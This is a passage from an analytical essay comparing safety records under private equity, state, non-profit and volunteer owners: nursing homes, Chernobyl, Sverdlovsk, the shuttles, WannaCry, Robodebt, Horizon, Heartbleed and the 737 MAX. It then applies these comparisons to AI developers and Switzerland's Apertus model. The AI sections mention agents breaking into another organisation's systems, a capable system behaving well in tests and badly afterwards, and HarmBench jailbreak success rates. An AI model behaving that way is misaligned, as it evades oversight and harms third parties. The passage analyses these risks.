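The clearest case of a change in ownership causing deaths is in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The study used records of 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Most of these patients were recovering after a hospital stay, and about one in six died in the home or within 90 days of leaving it.

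In the first comparison, the chance of death at the sold homes rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to other for-profit homes. But the sold homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, who were less likely to die wherever they went, and this could hide the harm from worse care.

To correct for this, the researchers used the distance between patients' homes and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a nearby nursing home, and living close to one that private equity owns should not in itself affect a patient's health. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients who live near such a nursing home go there, compared with 100 of every 1,000 who live further away. If the two groups are equally ill but the nearby group has 3.6 more deaths per 1,000, those deaths must be among the extra 200 patients who went to the private equity home. Going there raised their risk of death by 3.6/200,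 or 1.8 percentage points.

Those numbers are invented, but they give an effect the same size as the real one. Gupta and colleagues found that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the chance of death by 11%, which is about 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients if one in six would otherwise have died. The effect appeared within 15 days of leaving the home and was still there after a year.

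The jump from 2% to 11% shows how much the estimate depends on the correction for healthier patients. If people who live near these homes also have worse hospitals, for example, the 11% is too high. Gupta and colleagues checked that distance was unrelated to the health problems they could observe, but they could not check this for unobserved problems. The estimate also applies most directly to patients who chose a home because it was close. A further calculation gave a similar average for all patients in the study, though some did slightly better under private equity.

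Changes inside the homes make the result more believable. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily work of moving and washing patients, provided 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the increase in deaths was mainly among lower-risk patients. The homes also complied less with care standards.

Families had little chance of noticing. Three-quarters of a typical home's income comes from the government, which pays a fixed amount per day whatever the quality of the care. Researchers have found that patients hardly respond even to the government's published star ratings. A home could therefore save money on staff without losing many customers. Hart and colleagues' model predicts that private owners will cut costs too far in this situation, although the comparison here was between two kinds of private owner.

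Debt added to the pressure to cut costs. Interest payments rose by more than 200% after the buyouts, and quality fell mainly at the homes with larger financial liabilities. The Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to rent them back. The chain could not keep up its payments and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

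Other studies have been less negative. According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier research on five chains in Ohio found little decline in quality but did not examine deaths. Homes owned by private equity did as well as others, or better, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another study found that private equity owners increased nursing hours where homes faced many competitors and reduced them where they faced few, which fits the idea that owners take more care when customers can go elsewhere.

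Hospitals have had similar problems. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites research in which private equity ownership raised complications among hospital patients by 25% and reduced staff by 11.6%, and a study in which such ownership made bankruptcy ten times as likely. Patients under anaesthetic are even less able than nursing home residents to judge the quality of their care.

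### Owners beyond the regulator's reach

Public ownership removes the profit motive, but it also makes the owner harder to punish. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants and hospitals under the US Clean Air Act, and public and private water utilities under the US Safe Drinking Water Act. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) gives the sample as more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities.

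Public owners broke the rules more often than private ones. According to Government Executive (2015), public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to violate the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to have committed the most serious class of violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules, according to a summary on a London School of Economics site. When public power plants and hospitals violated the law, they were 20% less likely to be fined.

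These differences are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 20 out of every 100 private plants broke the rules, a 9% higher rate would mean that about 22 out of every 100 public plants did. The comparison also uses different plants rather than the same plants before and after a sale. A town might own its water utility because no company wanted to serve the area, and the area's problems could explain some of the violations.

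Konisky and Teodoro argue that regulators have less power over other parts of government than over private companies. Fining a public utility takes money from taxpayers or customers, and the utility's managers may be more afraid of voters who object to higher water bills than of the fine. A public body can also appeal to politicians for help, which makes punishing it politically risky for the regulator. This is some evidence for Kalash's concern about states that regulate companies they partly own, even where the regulator and the owner are different parts of government. But Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, since governments could instead give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

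Private owners can also escape legal liability. A US law on toxic waste lets the government make companies pay to clean up their pollution. In the 1990s, some regional courts were more willing than others to make a parent company pay for damage its subsidiary had caused. The Supreme Court overruled those courts in United States v. Bestfoods (1998), giving parent companies stronger protection.

The ruling created a natural experiment because it changed the law without changing who owned the companies. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% more in the first group because the companies spent less on preventing pollution, not because they produced more. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, reports that one kind of prevention work fell by 15% to 17%.

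The increase came mostly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, according to Akey and Appel. This is close to a direct test of Shavell's theory that owners take less care when they cannot lose enough to cover the harm. A poor subsidiary could never have paid for a major clean-up, but before the ruling its parent might have had to. A study that looked only at who owned these plants would have missed this cause.

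Comparisons between listed and unlisted companies are harder to interpret. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) examined greenhouse gas emissions in the United States from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms were less likely than listed firms to pollute or to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Private firms with financial backers such as private equity did no better than listed ones. Shive and Forster controlled for industry, location and other differences, but companies choose whether to sell shares to the public, and a cautious family might both keep its company private and take more care to avoid pollution.

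*Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that small shareholders want cleaner companies than large shareholders do. If a company spends $10 million on reducing pollution, an owner of half the company loses $5 million and an owner of a millionth loses $10, but both breathe the same air. Independent private firms usually have a few large owners, so this theory would have predicted the opposite result, that they pollute more than listed firms. Within listed companies, though, Shive and Forster found lower emissions where mutual funds, which pool the savings of many people, held more of the shares. The size of each owner's stake may therefore matter, but it can't be the whole explanation.

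### Why the same kind of owner gets different results

Private equity firms owned many of the businesses in these studies, and safety under their ownership varied so much that the kind of owner isn't enough to predict it. Injuries fell at the factories they bought. Restaurants improved their health ratings after buyouts, according to research that Cohn and colleagues cite. But more patients died in nursing homes that private equity firms owned, and companies with financial backers polluted about as much as listed ones.

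Four conditions explain much of the variation in safety records: whether poor safety costs the owner money, whether customers can judge quality, whether a regulator can punish the owner, and how much the buyer borrowed. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Case | Does poor safety cost the owner? | Can customers judge it? | Can a regulator punish the owner? | Heavy borrowing? | What happened to safety |
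|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories after buyouts | Yes, in fines and lost work | Workers partly can | Yes | Yes | Injuries fell 11–15% |
| Reactors sold to power companies | Yes, in lost output | No | Yes, by closing the plant | Unclear | Same or better |
| British railways | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Unclear | No sign of harm |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Little | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Deaths rose 11% |
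| Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Little | Hardly | Less easily than private owners | No buyout | More violations than private ones |
| Subsidiaries after the Bestfoods ruling | Less than before | No | Less than before | No buyout | Toxic emissions rose 5–9% |

An owner's safety record seems to depend most on how much harm costs the owner. An injured worker stops work, may sue and brings in an inspector, and a damaged reactor earns nothing. By contrast, a nursing home that keeps a patient in bed longer may be paid for the extra days. Factory emissions mostly harm people outside the company, which may be why private equity owners improved workplace safety but not pollution.

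Customers' ability to judge safety matters less when accidents would be expensive for the owner even if customers did not react. Electricity customers do not know how well a reactor is maintained, yet the reactors that were sold were at least as safe afterwards as before. In nursing homes, customers could not see bad care, although they were the main people who could have punished it.

A regulator's powers matter for both public and private owners. Public utilities got away with more violations because fines had little effect on them, and chemical subsidiaries polluted more once their parent companies were protected from liability. Some harms are also hard for any regulator to detect. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively, at a cost to society far beyond what the companies would have to pay in court.

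Debt is the least certain of the four. The buyers of factories and nursing homes both borrowed heavily, but safety improved in the factories and declined in the nursing homes, so debt alone does not make a business dangerous. It probably makes owners look harder for savings, which they find partly by preventing accidents when accidents are expensive, and by cutting staff when nobody notices poor care.

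The six cases don't prove this explanation. With four conditions and so few cases, it is easy to fit the explanation to the results, especially since anyone filling in the table already knows how each case turned out. A better test would be to answer the questions for a new industry and predict the effect of a change of owner before looking at the accidents. The nursing home studies come closest to such a test, because private equity's effect on staffing varied with local competition, as the explanation predicts.

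### Applying the pattern to AI

The incentives of an AI developer's owners could also matter a good deal, because the developer doesn't bear the full loss from some failures. It may lose a paying customer if its browser agent deletes that customer's files. But when an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim bears much of the loss, as a factory's neighbours do with pollution.

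Customers can judge some of what they buy. A bank that wants an AI agent can hire testers, which gives it more information than a family has when choosing a nursing home. An ordinary user cannot tell how much more easily attackers can hijack one company's model than another's.

Regulators have less power over AI developers than Hausman's explanation requires. A company that bought a reactor knew that regulators could close the plant if it was unsafe, and that it would immediately lose income. California's fines for breaking a published safety framework are trivial by comparison. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI could cost the company more than those fines, but only after the harm has occurred.

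Large AI developers also have fixed bills, even if nobody borrowed money to buy them. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power resemble the rent that HCR ManorCare, a nursing home chain, had to pay after Carlyle sold its buildings. A company owes these payments even if it slows down to improve safety. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, which is unusual for a nursing home chain.

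Percentages from other industries, such as the 11% rise in deaths at nursing homes, don't show how much more dangerous an AI system would be under a different owner. Researchers can't yet calculate an equivalent figure for AI, for three reasons.

AI has no settled measure of safety. American employers all log injuries under the same definition, and reactor operators all report emergency shutdowns in the same way. AI companies decide for themselves what counts as an incident, so their counts before and after a change of owner might not be comparable. Cohn and colleagues could check companies' injury logs against government inspections, but AI has no inspection record of comparable length.

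AI technology also changes too quickly for a similar study. The buyout study compared the same workplaces over eight years, and the benefits did not appear until the second year after the sale. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time, and Google's models became much harder to hijack from one generation to the next without any change of owner. An 11% improvement from better management would be very hard to detect among changes of that size. There are also only about a dozen leading developers, too few to match each one that changes hands with five similar ones.

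Some of the most feared AI harms have never happened. Hausman had the same difficulty with nuclear meltdowns. She used fires and malfunctions as warning signs, assuming that a plant with fewer of them is also less likely to have a disaster. Engineers have decades of experience with how small reactor faults can grow into large ones, but nobody knows whether an AI developer whose agents rarely leave their test environments is also less likely to build a system that escapes human control. A very capable system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

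Waiting for disasters to provide the data would not work either. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, researchers should expect one catastrophe in the first decade, with about a 37% chance of none. They could not detect even a twofold difference in risk between types of owner from a single event.

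## Accidents under state, non-profit and volunteer owners

Researchers can study single accidents closely even when accidents are too rare to count. One accident can't show how often an owner fails, but it can refute a claim that allows no exceptions, such as the claim that only the pursuit of private profit causes dangerous failures. Organisations without shareholders have had such failures too, and official inquiries have examined several of them in more detail than anyone has yet examined an AI company, because inquiries can often question witnesses under oath and read internal papers.

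### The reactor at Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and regulated the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986.

Water cooled the reactor and absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. Other effects outweighed it in normal operation, but not when nearly all the control rods were pulled out.

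The control rods also had a fault. A rod slows the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but these rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly raised the power there. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

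Soviet engineers had known about this for three years. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) says the effect came to light at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design but never did, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators did not know its cause because the plants did not share such information.

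The operators then created the conditions that the designers had dismissed. They were preparing a test of the turbine, and the grid controller had asked them to keep supplying power for hours longer than planned. The reactor ran at half power and then its power dropped sharply, which let xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, build up in the core. To keep the reaction going, the operators pulled out almost all the control rods. The test plan called for 700 megawatts of heat, but they could reach only 200, and they changed the plan on the spot instead of stopping. A computer 50 metres from the controls took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the figure that would have warned them, and they did not know how much that figure mattered for safety.

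At Chernobyl, production targets put pressure on safety, much as profit can in a company. INSAG-7 lists among the causes a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, and notes that the reactor fell well short of the Soviet Union's own safety standards. The Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reports that some analysts in 1986 suspected the authorities of giving up some safety to hold down running costs and please planners in Moscow. That was speculation, but a state planner who accepts a less safe reactor to save money makes the same trade-off a shareholder would.

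In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking rules. They did not mention the fault in the control rods, and the IAEA's advisers accepted their account. Six years later the advisers withdrew much of it after learning that some of the rules had never existed, though they still thought the operators had made very bad decisions. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and went to prison for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised version was wrong about how the cooling water behaved. He and the reactor's designers each had an obvious interest in shifting the blame to the other.

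A safer reactor was already technically possible before the accident. Afterward, the same state reduced the void coefficient and sped up the shutdown systems at its other reactors of this type.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues documented 66 deaths in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They mapped where 66 of the victims, including some who survived, had probably spent their days that week, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction on 2 April and hardly ever did for the rest of the month. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

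The cause of the spores' escape is less certain. Infection Control Today attributes it to a faulty filter, relying partly on Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, but Meselson and colleagues left the question open.

The evidence about what happened afterwards is much better. Officials blamed contaminated meat for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospitals' records. The lie may have led to more deaths, because those who died most commonly fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and a warning on the first day would have given doctors time to hand out antibiotics. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April.

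The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning biological weapons, so admitting the accident would also have revealed a treaty violation. It hid the truth more successfully from the city's own doctors than from foreign governments. After press reports appeared in 1980, American analysts re-examined satellite images from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, according to the National Security Archive. A company would also have wanted to hide such a release, but few companies can send secret police to seize a hospital's records.

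### Two lost space shuttles

NASA, the US space agency, lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints between sections of the booster rockets. Hot gas leaked through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The forecast was 26°F (−3°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that they did this "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol therefore had a profit motive, but the pressure came from a public agency. The NASA officials with the final say did not know about the engineers' objection, or that a manager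 below them had waived a launch restriction related to the rings for six flights in a row. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the discussion with Thiokol.

The schedule explains much of the haste. NASA had promised routine, economical flights and planned 24 a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained the agency. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how NASA cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers wanted for spare parts and other logistics, then took parts from one shuttle to fly another. Of about 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight, 45 came from other shuttles. NASA also launched satellites for paying customers and rearranged missions to suit them. The commission found no sign that anyone outside the agency had pressed NASA to launch Challenger.

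The Columbia accident is a rough test of how much those customers mattered, because President Reagan had taken NASA out of the business of launching private satellites after Challenger. Schedule pressure still came back. In January 2003 foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) attributes the renewed pressure largely to the International Space Station, because managers had committed to delivering a section of it by a fixed date. The shuttle programme's budget had also lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The board thought NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

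The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls part of that culture the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises her argument that each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged O-rings or a foam strike, staff became more willing to treat the damage as normal. A company can fall into this habit as easily as a government agency.

NASA acted very differently afterwards from the Soviet Union, although both owners were states. Public inquiries took testimony from the people involved and published their findings. But this openness did not guarantee reform. NASA created the safety office that the Challenger commission had recommended but did not give it direct authority over safety across the agency.

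### A stolen spying tool and unpatched hospitals

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The NSA kept the flaw secret for spying instead of reporting it to protect Windows users. Former officials told the Washington Post that it did so for more than five years. Then someone stole the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

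On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries. The number might have been far higher if a security researcher had not found and activated a kill switch that evening.

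The WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, although Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target. BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* reports at least 6,900 cancelled appointments, and *NHS cyber attack*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an estimate of more than 19,000.

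The NHS had several warnings before WannaCry. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that the government told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from old systems such as Windows XP, and that trusts received urgent alerts in March and April 2017 to install the fix. The National Audit Office found that the health department itself had been told of the risk of cyber attacks a year before WannaCry.

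A private company wrote the flawed software, but two public bodies contributed to the cancelled operations. The NSA gained intelligence by keeping the flaw secret, and British patients suffered part of the resulting harm. This resembles the earlier example of officials who count only their own citizens' losses. An intelligence agency with an AI model that finds software flaws would have to decide much more often whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

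### Software that accused innocent people

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The government divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight. The person would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed.

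The calculations in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as officials intended, so better engineering would not have helped. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would need a change in the law, but ministers wanted budget savings and the scheme went ahead without one. The government kept defending it until a court case in 2019, and later repaid more than A$700 million.

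In Britain, the state-owned Post Office used the accounting system Horizon, supplied by the private company Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear missing from a branch. The Post Office insisted the system was reliable, demanded the money from the people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought about 700 of those cases. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's bugs could have caused the shortfalls.

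Bugs in accounting software are common under any owner. The convictions happened because the Post Office would not admit to the bugs in Horizon, its accounting software. Its whole business ran on Horizon, and admitting any bug would have cast doubt on earlier prosecutions. By 2013 its lawyers had warned that an expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs, yet the Post Office fought the branch managers in court for years afterwards.

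### Heartbleed, a flaw in free software

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2012 it gained a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive the letter followed by whatever else was in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

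A volunteer, then a doctoral student, wrote the code containing the flaw that became known as Heartbleed, and a second developer reviewed it without noticing the mistake. The flaw lasted two years and affected roughly half a million trusted websites. The developers published the fix, a simple length check, on the day they announced the flaw.

The OpenSSL project, whose code contained the Heartbleed flaw, had no shareholders to satisfy, but it was short of people. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote in 2014 that it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, with most of its income coming from consulting and support contracts. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL but paid almost nothing towards it, since each could hope that somebody else would check the code. After Heartbleed, more than a dozen of them pledged at least $100,000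 a year each to support such projects. Heartbleed therefore shows that such a flaw can occur without a profit-seeking developer, though profit-seeking companies may still have contributed to it.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing, a commercial developer, provides a useful comparison. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a wrong reading, so the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

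A US House committee reported in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under intense pressure over cost and schedule. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new model without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed the training. That gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, which it left out of the pilots' manual. The aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the planes keep flying.

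The link between the pursuit of profit and the danger is unusually clear in this case. But Chernobyl, where insiders knew about a design problem, the operators did not, and the regulator was too weak, had many of the same failings.

### The pressures that took the place of profit

| Case | Main pressure | Profit-seeking companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Production targets, secrecy | None |
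| Sverdlovsk | Secrecy about illegal weapons | None |
| Challenger | Flight schedule, prestige | Thiokol, satellite customers |
| Columbia | Space station schedule, budget cuts | NASA's contractors |
| WannaCry | Intelligence gathering; neglect at hospitals | Microsoft |
| Robodebt | Budget savings | Debt collectors, in a minor role |
| Horizon | Reputation, recovering money | Fujitsu |
| Heartbleed | Shortage of money and staff | Companies that used the software |
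| 737 MAX | Sales, cost and schedule | Boeing |

Schedules, quotas and savings targets, much like profit, reward managers for measurable results this year, at the risk of an accident that may never happen. A minister who has promised savings can be as reluctant to stop a scheme as a chief executive who has promised earnings.

Secrecy causes harm by keeping warnings from the people who need them. Companies keep secrets too, as Boeing did, but a state can also classify or confiscate evidence. Organisations protecting their prestige are reluctant to admit mistakes, and that reluctance can harm people long after the original fault, as it did at the Post Office.

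Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk are the clearest counterexamples to the claim that only profit causes such failures, since no company stood to profit from either. Profit could still make failures more common, and these two cases can't show whether it does. Every Soviet reactor belonged to the state, so any accident at one was a state accident, and a list of famous disasters omits the public bodies that ran dangerous equipment safely. The comparisons of safety records in other industries are better evidence about failure rates.

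The cases also count against the strong engineering thesis. In most of them, somebody knew about the problem beforehand and a remedy existed, such as a different control rod, a launch on a warmer day or a software update. The technology created the hazard, but people who could have reduced the risk had reasons not to, or never received the warning.

### Whether some accidents would happen under any management

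The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have serious accidents, whoever runs them and however well. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see in time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that there is no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

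This is a version of the engineering thesis, and it leads to the same kind of remedy that Yudkowsky and Soares propose for superintelligence. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he did not think better management could make them safe enough.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains fewer disasters than one might expect. He later classed Chernobyl and Challenger as ordinary failures because the weak parts were known and management had not dealt with them. Critics such as Andrew Hopkins object that he never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to measure. Without a measure, a defender of the theory can explain away a safe plant as lucky or less complex than it looked.

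Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents: US Navy aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and a power company's nuclear plant. These high-reliability organisations put safety first, duplicated important checks, trained constantly and let junior staff act on what they saw. On a carrier's deck, even a low-ranking sailor can halt flight operations. The Navy is public and the power company belonged to investors, so high reliability is possible under either kind of owner. The Columbia board judged the shuttle programme by a similar standard and found that it fell short.

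The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had a public owner, a huge budget and military discipline, and none had ever detonated by accident, so they seemed to support the high-reliability view. Sagan searched the archives for close calls. If the Berkeley researchers were right, he should have found few serious ones, and backup systems should have contained them. If Perrow was right, he should have found dangerous interactions nobody had foreseen, some caused by the safety measures.

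During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near a radar station in Greenland. It had been flying there partly to confirm that the station was still standing, so that a broken communications link would not be mistaken for a Soviet attack. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

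Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted this record better, though he could not say how close any incident had come to causing war. He also found that military units played down their mistakes to avoid blame, which kept others from learning from them. This happened under a single public owner that had strong reasons to prevent an accidental explosion.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably an ordinary failure by Perrow's test. The system was complex, because hundreds of agents influenced one another in ways that OpenAI had not planned. But the attack lasted for days and followed several warnings, so staff had time to intervene. They would have much less time if agents acted on one another's output within seconds, across many companies' systems. A new owner would not slow such agents down unless it chose to.

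## AI built by public bodies, and proposals for public ownership

A few public bodies already build language models, so there is some evidence of how developers without shareholders behave. Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented of these models.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. They published the training code and data recipes as well as the models.

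Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. The Apertus team left out text from any site whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including text collected before the owner opted out. It also filtered out personal information and toxic material.

A model can memorize a passage if it is trained many times to predict every token in it. The Apertus team therefore did not train its model to predict some tokens, which it chose with a formula based on the 50 tokens before each one. The model reproduced passages it had seen 128 times no better than passages it had never seen. The method failed for some famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which appear online in many slightly different copies. A changed line break alters which tokens the formula excludes, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens that were excluded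 in another.

The main training run used up to 4,096 chips and took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took roughly 75 times as many.

The team tested Apertus and other models on HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons. The models in this selection of the results have a far wider range of owners than the leading developers do.

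| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi state bodies | 7.0% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European consortium with EU funding | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 10.6% |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona's public supercomputing centre | 14.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 22.5% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8% |
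| Teuken 7B | German consortium with state funding | 45.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 49.4% |

Publicly funded models came first and second, but another came second to last, and Alibaba's model beat most of them. The type of owner was a poor predictor of the score, though the models also differ in size and age, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Apertus did much worse when the request included a jailbreak (36.2%) than when it was direct (10.3%). Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to train it to resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove that resistance with further training. They expect whoever offers Apertus to the public to add filters. Their reasoning is sound enough, but this approach leaves part of the safety work to others, much as OpenAI's advice to users of its Atlas browser does.

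The developers also tested by hand whether Apertus would help with weapons or medical disinformation, and judged that nothing they found justified delaying the release. A later evaluation was similarly weakened by a developer's involvement. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) describes a test of a system that uses Apertus to answer questions from World Bank documents. It calls the test independent, but one of the two evaluators was EPFL's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, which was instrumental in building the model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

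Public ownership doesn't guarantee that a developer will stay as open as it was. AIAL, which grades developers' summaries of their training data, gave the first version of Apertus 92.9% for transparency, its highest score at the time. It gave version 1.5 only 54.2%, noting that the summary didn't explain how the developers used web crawlers. But in *Apertus v1.5*, AIAL also finds that the new summary largely meets the same standards as the old one, so the scores may exaggerate the decline.

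### Hazards that Apertus lacks

Apertus is much less capable than the leading models. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company, who estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Artificialy builds products on Apertus, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap. But this is a single estimate, and Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instruct* page has no current score to check it against.

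The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, part of the project's own publicity, describes the model as competitive with top open models of the same size. But Swissinfo reports that the team's own tests show the original 70-billion-parameter version well behind similar models in programming, mathematics and reasoning. A public body that wants users and funding evidently has some of the same reasons to advertise as a company.

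The Swiss institutions made some hazards smaller through their choices. They gave up useful data to respect website owners' wishes, and they do not need to keep people chatting to sell subscriptions. A company could adopt the same data rules, though, and a law could require it to.

Other hazards are smaller because the model is weaker. Apertus would be unlikely to break into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did, since it is poor at programming and at tasks with many steps. But the model's weakness also depends partly on the owner. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A state with a larger budget might decide to compete, even though it too has no shareholders.

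Like other language models, Apertus is still vulnerable to prompt injection. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better at using software tools, which makes it more useful but also lets a successful attacker do more with it. The team can't recall a version once people have downloaded it, so the policy of openness could become dangerous if a later version is good at hacking.

### Falcon and SEA-LION

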